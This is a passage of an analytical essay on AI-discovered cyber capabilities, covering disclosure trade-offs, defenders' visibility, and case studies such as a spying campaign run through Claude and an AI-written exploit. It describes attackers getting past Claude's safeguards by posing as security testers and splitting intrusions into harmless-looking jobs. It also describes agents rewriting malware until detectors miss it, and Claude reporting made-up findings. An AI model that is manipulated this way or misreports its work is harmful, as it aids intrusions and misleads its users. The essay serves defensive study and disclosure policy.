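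Some secret attacks also reach many victims. Bilge and Dumitras say that the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. In 2025, criminals exploited flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which large companies use to manage their finances and orders. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), dates the first confirmed use to 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch, and reports suspicious activity a month earlier. In late September, the attackers emailed executives at numerous organisations and claimed to have stolen their data. Axelrod and Iliev would expect criminals to behave this way. The attackers had no reason to save the flaws for a better occasion, and once they had the data, they could demand money even after Oracle fixed the flaws.

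More than one group may also share a secret. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of 2025's zero-day attacks to spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, a first in their records. A spyware company can supply the same undisclosed flaw to many buyers, so dozens of attackers may use it while defenders know nothing about it.

Comparing the two phases is also a problem because one follows the other. Public attacks surge after disclosure, whether disclosure comes in the first month or the thirtieth. A longer exclusive window adds harm without preventing that surge, unless the vendor quietly fixes the flaw or users move to newer software in the meantime. The data therefore show that a flaw is dangerous when many attackers know of it, but not that defenders are better off not knowing about it.

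### Where knowledge helps defenders most

Shevlane and Dafoe ask when publishing dangerous research helps defenders more than attackers. Their answer also shows where defenders lose most by not knowing something, because they lose more when the knowledge would have helped them more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It most helps those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". How much it helps defenders depends on whether they would have found out by themselves, how many people would then work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

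They argued in 2020 that AI would often fail the last two tests. Much of the concern then was about AI that imitates people, and such misuse exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix. A system that detects artificial voices might have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the developers of Grover, a model that wrote false news articles, discarded the articles their own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector on many new examples.

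Finding software flaws is the AI capability that now causes the most alarm. It belongs to computer security, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought knowledge helps defenders most. The table applies their conditions to three harmful uses.

| Condition | Finding software flaws | Imitating a voice for fraud | Helping to make a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders use the same ability? | Yes, to find flaws and repair them | Partly, to train detectors | Partly, to develop treatments |
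| Does a good solution exist? | Yes, for each flaw, though not for the capability | Only partial ones, such as calling back to confirm | For some pathogens |
| Can it reach everyone quickly? | Often, though hospitals and other users may update slowly | No, because people have to change their habits | Order screening perhaps, vaccines rarely |
| How much does secrecy help attackers? | A great deal | Moderately, until people learn to be suspicious | Mainly by preventing the quicker steps |

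For software, the answers depend on how quickly users install patches. Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 study in which about 30 percent of disclosed flaws still had no patch a month later. A capability that exposes flaws in equipment nobody maintains, such as an old medical scanner, is more like the master key than a browser bug.

AI also widens the Goldilocks zone. The operator in the GreyNoise case used agents that wrote the exploits, so a person with little skill might now be able to do the same. Only the people who discover a secret capability and those they tell can use it, but once it is public, many more attackers can use it than could have in 2020, and defenders have less time to benefit from knowing about it.

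### When both sides search harder

Even where knowledge helps defenders, it may help attackers more at first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model of zero-days. A program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random and independently. If defenders repair everything they find, the expected number of flaws that only attackers know is

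*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

If both sides search equally hard, the number of flaws known only to attackers rises with search effort until each side has found half of all the flaws, then falls. When both have searched only a little, they have mostly found different flaws, so defenders miss nearly all of those the attackers find. As the search continues, defenders eventually find almost everything, leaving attackers little to exploit.

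The model also shows what exclusive knowledge of a better search method is worth. Take a program with 100 flaws.

| | Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use older methods | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Only attackers have a good AI method | 50 | 10 | 45 |
| Both have it | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Only attackers have an excellent one | 90 | 10 | 81 |
| Both have it | 90 | 90 | 9 |

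The more powerful a hidden capability is, the more attackers gain from defenders not having it. If defenders do not know about the good method, attackers have 20 more secret flaws than if they do. With the excellent method, the difference is 72.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this rise and fall. The first is that a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop attacks there. The second is that defenders can cover every weak point with enough effort. The third is that attackers can exploit the gaps when defenders put in less effort, and the fourth is that an attack's overall success depends on its success at the individual points. The third condition certainly holds for software, but the others are less certain.

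To stop attacks through a flaw, defenders must repair it as well as find it. Suppose they repair only half of the flaws they find, perhaps because maintainers have a backlog. As the number of flaws each side finds rises from 10 to 50 to 90 of the 100, the number that attackers can use rises from 9.5 to 37.5 to 49.5. At this repair rate, more searching by both sides helps attackers, however many flaws the two sides have already found.

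Defenders also find it hard to cover every weak point, and attackers may need only one to get into a hospital. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, attackers have a 99 percent chance of knowing the one that defenders missed. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

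Overlap between AI searches favours defenders because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe show, it reduces the number of flaws that only attackers know. If equally thorough searches found exactly the same flaws, attackers would know of none that defenders didn't. The benefit is limited because AI searches overlap much less on hard flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, which could favour either attackers or defenders.

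For some kinds of defence, growth on both sides may never start to favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could ever fire enough interceptors to cover every path a missile might take, so larger arsenals on both sides would mean more hits. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. The outcome there probably depends on whether protection works against many pathogens at once, as clean indoor air does, or has to be developed for each one.

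## What defenders can see of attackers' use

The attackers' exclusive window ends when defenders find the capability themselves, someone leaks it, or the attackers reveal it by using it. Defenders can search for the capability without knowing anything about the attackers. Leaks depend mostly on luck, such as whether a group member sells the method or leaves a server unsecured. Whether use reveals the capability depends on what defenders can see, which is often very little.

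In the hospital example, a break-in reveals the group's capability only if the hospital notices the break-in, its investigators find the flaw that the group used, somebody realises that an AI model found the flaw, and the news reaches a defender who can act on it. If the chances of these steps are 50, 40, 30 and 50 percent, a break-in has a 3 percent chance of revealing the capability. The window does not end if investigators find only the flaw.

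Let *d* be the yearly rate at which defenders would find the capability by searching, *l* the yearly rate of leaks, *n* the number of attacks per year and *v* the chance that one attack reveals the capability. If the rates are constant and independent, the exclusive window lasts on average

1/(*d* + *l* + *nv*) years.

With *d* = 1, *l* = 0.25 and *v* = 0.03, which are again only illustrative values, a group that used the capability to break into 36 hospitals a year would keep it secret for about five months on average. A government that used it twice a year would keep it secret for about nine months, only slightly less than if it never used it.

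### Six sources of evidence

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on how defenders learn about attackers, lists six sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The exact requests that users make to a hosted model | Open-weight models run in private; the full picture when attackers use several providers |
| Forensics after an attack | Malicious code, the speed of the attack, sometimes the attackers' own files | Attacks that nobody notices, reports or investigates closely |
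| Underground forums | What criminals buy, sell and think of AI tools | Skilled groups, which rarely talk there |
| Public attack tools | Techniques that anyone can now use | Better tools that attackers keep private |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under known conditions | Whether anyone is doing it to real victims |
| Defenders' own use of models | What models can do on real software | Attackers' different tools and aims |

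Capability tests and defenders' own use show what attackers could do. To learn what any attacker has actually done, defenders need the other four.

Forums can mislead defenders about the most capable attackers. The essay cites Dupont and colleagues, who collected criminals' online conversations from January to July 2025 and found that the criminals were generally sceptical that AI helped with attacks. Yet Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September a Chinese state-sponsored group was running most of a spying operation through Claude. Both can be right, because spies have no reason to discuss their methods with criminals.

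Public attack tools are easier to study. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers had been using one such tool, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, health care and other sectors since at least August 2026. Defenders can run the same tool on their own networks and see what it finds. The result is only a lower bound on what attackers can do, and some public tools are incomplete. For example, the maker of HexStrike AI withheld parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

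Defenders' own successes with AI also suggest what attackers could do. An AI agent called XBOW ranked first on a platform where companies pay outsiders to find flaws, so attackers with similar software could presumably find flaws too. But defenders often run such tools on a narrow set of systems, for a limited time and with nobody trying to stop them.

### What provider logs show

A company that hosts a model can see exactly what its users ask for, so its logs are the most detailed of these sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

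But a provider may not know who is sending a request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole access keys for AI services during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. SecurityBrief US reports that an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. In both cases the requests would at first have looked like a legitimate customer's. Other attackers pool many accounts behind a relay. Google found a group linked to China combining Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts in this way, which can leave each provider able to see only part of the group's activity.

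The purpose of a request may be just as unclear, because someone who wants to repair a flaw begins by asking the model the same question as someone who wants to exploit it. Outsiders learn only what the provider chooses to publish.

### Why private use of an open-weight model leaves no log

The provider of a hosted model can record every prompt and answer because they pass through its computers. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no prompts to record, no account to ban and no sign that the attacker has found an ability it missed.

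A website that offers a model's parameters may count downloads, but a criminal's download looks like anyone else's. An attacker who rents computers leaves a record with the rental company, though it may show little more than hours of use.

To get this privacy, attackers have to use a somewhat weaker model, since open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. According to the essay, they will probably accept that if open-weight models give similar results for the money, if safeguards on hosted models become too strict, or if the attack doesn't need the strongest model. Stricter safeguards on hosted models may therefore reduce how much defenders can see of attackers' use.

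Private use is a particular problem for latent capabilities. Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model without defenders seeing it, and fine-tuning is the elicitation method most likely to uncover capabilities that the developer's tests missed.

### Traces after an attack

When attackers use a private model, defenders have to rely mostly on the evidence an attack leaves behind. In some malicious programs, that evidence is easy to find. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, sends a description of the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and gets back instructions on where to tap. Anyone who examines its code can see which model it contacts.

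A model-written program that runs without a model has no such connection. Analysts then look for stylistic clues in the code, which attackers can remove, or for an attacker working faster than a person could, which attackers can avoid by slowing down. Investigators occasionally get into the attackers' own servers. The security company Gambit, for example, obtained the instructions one group had given Anthropic's coding agent.

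Most attacks never receive this much attention. The essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15 percent of cybercrime to law enforcement. It adds that many investigations don't go deep enough to establish whether AI was involved.

AI can also help attackers evade detection. Anthropic describes a group, apparently working for the Russian state, whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. But Google's analysts say that the automated attack frameworks they now see in use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. They expect the frameworks to become stealthier.

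### The SQLite flaw, July 2025

Reports of AI in real attacks are relevant to hidden capabilities only if attackers got a model to do something defenders did not know models could do. If attackers used a known AI capability to find an unknown flaw, or did not use AI at all, defenders face an ordinary zero-day.

In 2025, Google's threat analysts found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day attack, but could not tell which flaw they meant to use. They passed the signs to colleagues, who used Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, to find the flaw. It was an error in SQLite, a popular database program, now identified as CVE-2025-6965. Google said that only attackers had known of it, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Joyce (2025), head of Google's threat intelligence, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person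 doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand while the attackers got ready.

Public records confirm the flaw but not Google's account of the attackers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the official entry in the public catalogue of flaws, credits a Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". It dates public knowledge of the flaw to 27 June, 18 days before Google's announcement. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency added an assessment that lists a proof of concept but no real attacks. That fits Google's claim that it stopped the attackers in time, but it would fit equally well if they had never come close to using the flaw. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the signs it had found.

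If Google is right, only the attackers knew about the flaw. Nothing in Google's account suggests that they found it with AI, so the case does not show a hidden capability. The AI ability that mattered was the defenders' ability to search for the flaw. They also needed the traces, which did not identify the flaw but gave Google a reason to look for it in time.

### A spying campaign run through Claude, September 2025

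The group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers' software split each intrusion into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

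In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

At the peak of its activity, the group sent Claude several requests per second, and the sustained traffic eventually led to its detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries.

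This is the closest of the three cases to a hidden capability. Two months earlier, Joyce had written that Google had seen nothing like an agentic attack, one that AI carries out largely by itself. By June, Anthropic had seen a criminal use Claude for intrusions, but with people directing the work. Anthropic had expected these capabilities to develop, but says the speed of the change stood out. The attackers had therefore probably got more out of Claude than defenders had yet seen anyone get in a real attack.

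But defenders already broadly knew about these abilities. Joyce fully expected such attacks, and the campaign relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. The attackers added software to coordinate those tools, which was a better setup for known abilities, so the case shows an elicitation gap at most. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is impossible to tell how long any exclusive window lasted. It also saw only the group's use of Claude, and the group may have used other models for some of the work.

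### A zero-day exploit written with AI, May 2026

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals were planning to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a short program that let someone with a valid username and password bypass the second login check (two-factor authentication) in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. Google told the tool's maker and says its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the maker has issued a patch and that the criminals' own mistakes probably also interfered with the exploit.

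Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit code contained tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score, which are good signs that a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

Google also argues that AI models are good at finding this type of flaw. The programmer had built in an exception that contradicted the security check. Ordinary scanners look for crashes and similar errors, so they would not have flagged this code, but a model can detect the contradiction by reading it. A careful person could also find it that way, so AI involvement is plausible but unproven.

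Google does not think the criminals used Gemini, and it did not identify the model they did use. If they ran an open-weight model in private, there may be no log that would identify it. By then AISLE had been finding unknown flaws with AI for months, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so the criminals' use of AI on an unknown flaw does not seem to have involved a new kind of ability. We cannot rule out that the model's developer had underestimated what it could do, since nobody outside the group knows which model it was.

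### Whether any 2026 case meets the stricter test

The best-documented cases from later in 2026 do not clearly show a hidden capability either. In November, Google described a system it called exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on an exposed server. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the system combined several AI agents and used both hosted and locally run models. Without human involvement, it compared widely used software before and after each patch, inferred which flaw the patch repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it. Comments in Russian and data from victims pointed to Russian-speaking operators interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

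Google had not seen attackers automate the whole process before, but since the spring researchers had been publishing benchmarks of how well models exploit patched flaws, so the underlying ability was not hidden. Like the operator in the GreyNoise case, the attackers went after systems whose owners had not yet installed the patch. Google says that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that the new problem is speed and scale.

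Anthropic's September report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Its most promising candidate for a capability that attackers discovered before defenders is a Russian group's use of agents to rewrite malware whenever a security product detected it. But Google Threat Intelligence Group had already described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that used a model to disguise its own code. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which defenders could also buy and test.

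To establish that attackers used a hidden capability, investigators would have to know which model the attackers used, when they first got the ability out of it, and what defenders believed about the model at that time. Investigators rarely know all three. In the May case Google could not name the model, and in the spying campaign Anthropic knew the model but gave no starting date.

### Why few known cases are weak evidence

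All these cases came to light because something went wrong for the attackers. The spies sent thousands of requests through a company that was watching. The criminals in the May case lost their exploit before they could use it widely, the operators of exploit_agent left a server open, and whoever was preparing to attack SQLite left signs that Google noticed. A careful group that runs a private model, picks a few targets and goes undetected makes none of these mistakes, and the more successful its secret use is, the less likely anyone is to report it.

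Suppose attackers have used hidden capabilities in ten campaigns, and each campaign has the same chance *r* of becoming public and being recognised for what it was. The chance that none does is

(1 − *r*)^10.

If attackers had used the capability in ten attacks, and investigators had an independent 50 percent chance of recognising each use, the chance that no case would be known is about 0.1 percent. The absence of known cases would then be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than ten. With a 5 percent chance of recognising each use, that figure rises to about 60 percent, and the absence of known cases is very weak evidence. The true chance of recognition is probably low, because investigators have to notice the attack and then recognise what the model did.

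The same selection distorts the picture of attackers in general. Imagine 100 AI-assisted campaigns, 80 noisy and 20 quiet. If 30 percent of the noisy ones and 2 percent of the quiet ones become public, people will hear of about 24 noisy campaigns and probably no quiet ones. They might reasonably but wrongly conclude that attackers who use AI are careless.

Collecting reports in a database does not solve this. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, draws on news about a Google report, so it can include only what Google saw and chose to publish. One discovery can also look like several, as when Otto and Markovic both describe exploit_agent using evidence from the same server.

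A sudden rise in unexplained break-ins of one kind could be the first sign of a hidden capability, even if no single case reveals it. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. However, widely known AI tools or better detection could account for this increase.

### Why reports may also exaggerate

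Companies that report threats may gain from alarm. Google uses its threat reports to offer readers demonstrations of its security products. In its report on the spying campaign, Anthropic argues that the abilities the attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful. After Anthropic's September 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified".

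Both companies also tend to announce firsts. Google has claimed the first AI agent to foil a real attack, the first zero-day exploit developed with AI and the first exploitation without a human in the loop. Anthropic has claimed the first large-scale attack carried out mostly without people. Each claim is narrow enough that it may well be true, but together they make a fairly gradual change look like a series of sudden jumps. Some statements go well beyond the evidence. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the Google analyst John Hultquist makes the claim in the title, although nobody can have observed every threat actor.

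This bias does not make up for the shortage of reports, because it affects how companies describe the reported cases, while secrecy keeps other cases off the record. Details that outsiders can check, such as a numbered flaw and its patch, deserve the most trust, along with admissions that could hurt sales, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude made up results. Claims about how new or autonomous an attack was deserve less trust because they rest on private logs and the company's own definitions.

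Decoy systems could give defenders evidence that depends less on victims or model providers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes decoys that attract AI agents and extract information from them. A decoy's owner can record an attack whether the attacker uses a hosted model or a private one, and can publish the record without embarrassing a customer. But decoys would mostly catch attackers who scan large parts of the internet, and a group that chooses hospitals to attack one at a time might never encounter a decoy.

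## Whom to tell, when, and how much

Suppose a university researcher, rather than the criminal group, is the first to get the released model to find serious flaws in hospital software. If the researcher tells nobody, the software's makers won't look for those flaws and the model's developer won't restrict the use that exposes them. But information that helps these defenders may also help criminals. A full account of the setup would let anyone repeat it. Even just knowing that the model is good at finding flaws in medical software would save criminals much of the work of deciding what to try.

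### When silence does more harm than disclosure

Let *q* be the chance that attackers already know of the capability or soon will. Let *Hs* be the harm they would do by using it in secret, and *Hd* the harm that would follow disclosure. If the researcher keeps quiet, harm follows only if attackers know, so the expected harm is *q* × *Hs*. The researcher should therefore disclose when

*q* × *Hs* > *Hd*.

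If secret use would cause 100 units of harm and publication 20, the researcher should publish once *q* exceeds 20 percent. Privately notifying those who can fix the problem might cut the harm after disclosure to 5, which would lower the threshold to 5 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, the expected harm is 10 units from silence, 20 from publication and 5 from private notice, so private notice would be the best option and publication the worst.

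Nobody knows *q*, but the studies of rediscovered software flaws give a rough idea of its size. Even the lowest rate, Ablon and Bogart's 5.7 percent in a year, exceeds the threshold for private notice. Only the Android rate, 21.9 percent, exceeds the threshold for publication. These rates measure how often mostly well-meaning people found the same flaws, so they are only a proxy for how often attackers would.

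The chance that attackers have found the capability also grows while the researcher waits. If they know nothing today but find such capabilities at a rate of 0.5 per year, the chance passes 5 percent after about five weeks and 20 percent after about five months. A researcher who decides to stay silent therefore needs to set a date for reconsidering that decision.

The rule adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Publication mainly hurts organisations that are slow to install fixes, such as small hospitals, while silence hurts whichever victims the attackers choose. Someone especially concerned about the hospitals might want a higher threshold for publication than one based on total harm alone.

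In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asked why computer experts distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. Swire answered that disclosure affects attackers and defenders separately, and that the size of each effect varies between fields.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
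| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

In the open-source case, attackers can probe a system repeatedly with little effort, so they will probably learn its weaknesses anyway. That makes *q* high, and many outside defenders can help with repairs, which keeps *Hd* low. When an army hides a trap, by contrast, the enemy may get only one chance to discover it, and publishing its location would help few defenders. A hidden AI capability usually belongs under information sharing, because both attackers and defenders could use the news.

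Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. This describes hospitals well, but not the makers of their software, since there may be only a few makers and the researcher can write to each one.

Swire's model also includes how much attackers learn from each attack. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2004) objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. The same objection applies to *q*. Estimates of it will probably be too low as well, because a researcher who has spent months on a discovery may well overestimate how long anyone else would need.

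There is better evidence that the way people disclose a flaw affects *Hd*. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target population.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Limited disclosure of software flaws normally follows a routine. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that maintains the software, or to a coordinator if several companies are affected or the company doesn't answer. Everyone who knows agrees to keep quiet for a set period, called an embargo. The company writes and releases a fix, and then the finder or coordinator publishes the details.

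The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken such reports since 1988. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the routine as a hard-won compromise between researchers and companies. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and researchers could warn other affected companies during that time. Without a deadline, a company could suppress a report forever and would have much less reason to fix the flaw.

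O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted this routine to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. Their scheme has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers, discover a dangerous capability. A coordinator, preferably in the US government, collects the reports, judges how serious they are and passes on the important ones. Defenders, who include government agencies, AI companies and firms such as those that make DNA to order, then act on those reports.

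The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the news spreads. O'Brien and colleagues say this requires that attackers either do not yet know of the capability or have no access to a model that has it.

In one invented scenario, a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The developer also tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws in several industries. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

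This case is easy because the developer finds the capability before release and defenders get a year. In the hospital case, an outsider discovers the capability after the model is in public use, so the two conditions may not hold for long.

O'Brien and colleagues also named four gaps that would keep their scheme from working in 2024:

- **Evaluation.** Tests could not reliably track what models can do, and people disagreed about which capabilities were dangerous.
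- **Reporting.** Companies feared leaks of trade secrets and action by regulators. Outside researchers had no clear place to send a report, and some might break the law merely by checking what a model could do, for instance if it produced nuclear secrets.
- **Coordination.** No US body had the staff or the task of sorting reports and passing them to the right agencies.
- **Defence.** Some threats had no agency responsible for them, especially newer ones such as a model that deceives its operators.

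They estimated that a coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap, but the office may receive more than 1,000. Once researchers had AI tools, the Linux kernel's security list alone was receiving five to ten reports a day. Those reports described single flaws, which are far more common than new capabilities, but an office open to the public would have to separate the two.

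### Where a finder can report in 2026

The scheme was meant to build on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. O'Brien and colleagues already thought the requirement's legal basis was shaky, because it relied on a power the government had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. In a shorter version of the proposal, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

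Kraprayoon and colleagues had suggested voluntary agreements as a substitute, with legal protection for what companies share. Companies still report voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. But voluntary reporting depends on companies being willing to disclose bad news about their own products, and it does little for outsiders.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the channels open to outsiders. They were writing about jailbreaks, but a researcher who had just discovered an AI capability would face much the same choices.

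OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign an agreement not to disclose what they find without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether they may warn a second company whose model has the same problem. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model does not pay, but anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other companies, and publish after agreeing on a date with Anthropic.

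Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Two reporting routes do not depend on a single company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement that lets its members share such information, though outsiders don't know how much they use it. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

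Barton-Cooper and Gleave would benefit from better channels, since both work on testing AI models and Gleave's organisation tests them for developers. But the terms of the companies' programmes are public, and they support the complaint.

Channels for reporting jailbreaks are also poorly suited to hidden capabilities. The hospital researcher may have no jailbreak to report, because the developer never trained the model to refuse the task. A reviewer who checks only for bypassed safeguards could reject the report as out of scope, even though the developer needs to know that the safeguard is missing.

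### No patch and no single owner

The embargo on an ordinary flaw ends when the repair is ready, but an AI capability may never have a repair. Even if the developer restricts its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, other companies' models may soon have the same capability.

The finder and the coordinator therefore need another way to decide when to end the embargo. They could set a fixed limit of a few months, long enough to repair the flaws that the capability exposes most easily, and lift the embargo early if anyone else seems to have made the discovery. A fixed limit will sometimes expire before defenders are ready, but without one the embargo could last indefinitely, and the hospitals would go on planning for a weaker model.

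If one model has a dangerous capability, rival models of similar size probably have it too, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments order tests of comparable models. Whoever found the capability would then have to tell competitors what to look for. Companies have been reluctant to share test results, partly because they fear losing trade secrets and partly because they do not know whether competition law allows it.

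But defenders don't all need the same information. In the hospital case, the researcher could divide it up like this.

| Recipient | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The exact setup, to reproduce the result and detect similar use | The unrepaired flaws themselves |
| Software makers | Each flaw and how to trigger it | The prompts and tools that found it |
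| Government coordinator | Evidence of how serious the capability is and which other models may share it | Working exploits |
| Hospitals | Which updates to install, how soon, and what to watch for | How the flaws work |

The developer is the only recipient who needs the method, which is the part most useful to attackers. But withholding the method helps only if it is hard to work out. Anthropic used a one-paragraph request to get Mythos Preview to find flaws, so anyone with access to the model who knew of the result could have repeated it.

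### Two findings that companies published

In the second half of 2026, AI companies made three discoveries about cryptography and handled each one differently. Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A future quantum computer could solve some of the problems now in use, so governments and companies have begun moving to replacements called post-quantum cryptography.

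HAWK, a method of signing digital documents, was a candidate for one of these replacements, and experts had examined it for two years. On 28 July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting a strength of 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the report, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

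Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publication endangered no one. With *Hd* close to zero, the rule favours disclosure however unlikely it is that attackers know. Anthropic also published an improved attack on AES, which protects data almost everywhere. But as Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, that attack works on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, not on the full version that people use.

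Anthropic's next results, published on 30 November, were more delicate because they concerned lattice problems, which involve finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. The main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rest on such problems, and organisations were already switching to them. Before publishing, Anthropic showed its results privately to outside cryptographers and the US government. The cryptographers, who called themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published their own assessment on the same day as the results. They found that the new attack would take more computation against the two standards than known attacks, and would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

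The assessment mattered because few readers can judge whether a mathematical advance endangers their bank accounts. But the group's preparations attracted attention before the assessment appeared. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) writes that *Nature* ran a story on 26 November about a possibly devastating breakthrough. Someone then noticed the group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. People took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel blames impatient commentators, but a group that appears only when there is news will always attract speculation. If the same experts met regularly and published routine assessments, one more meeting would reveal little.

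### A finding that companies kept private

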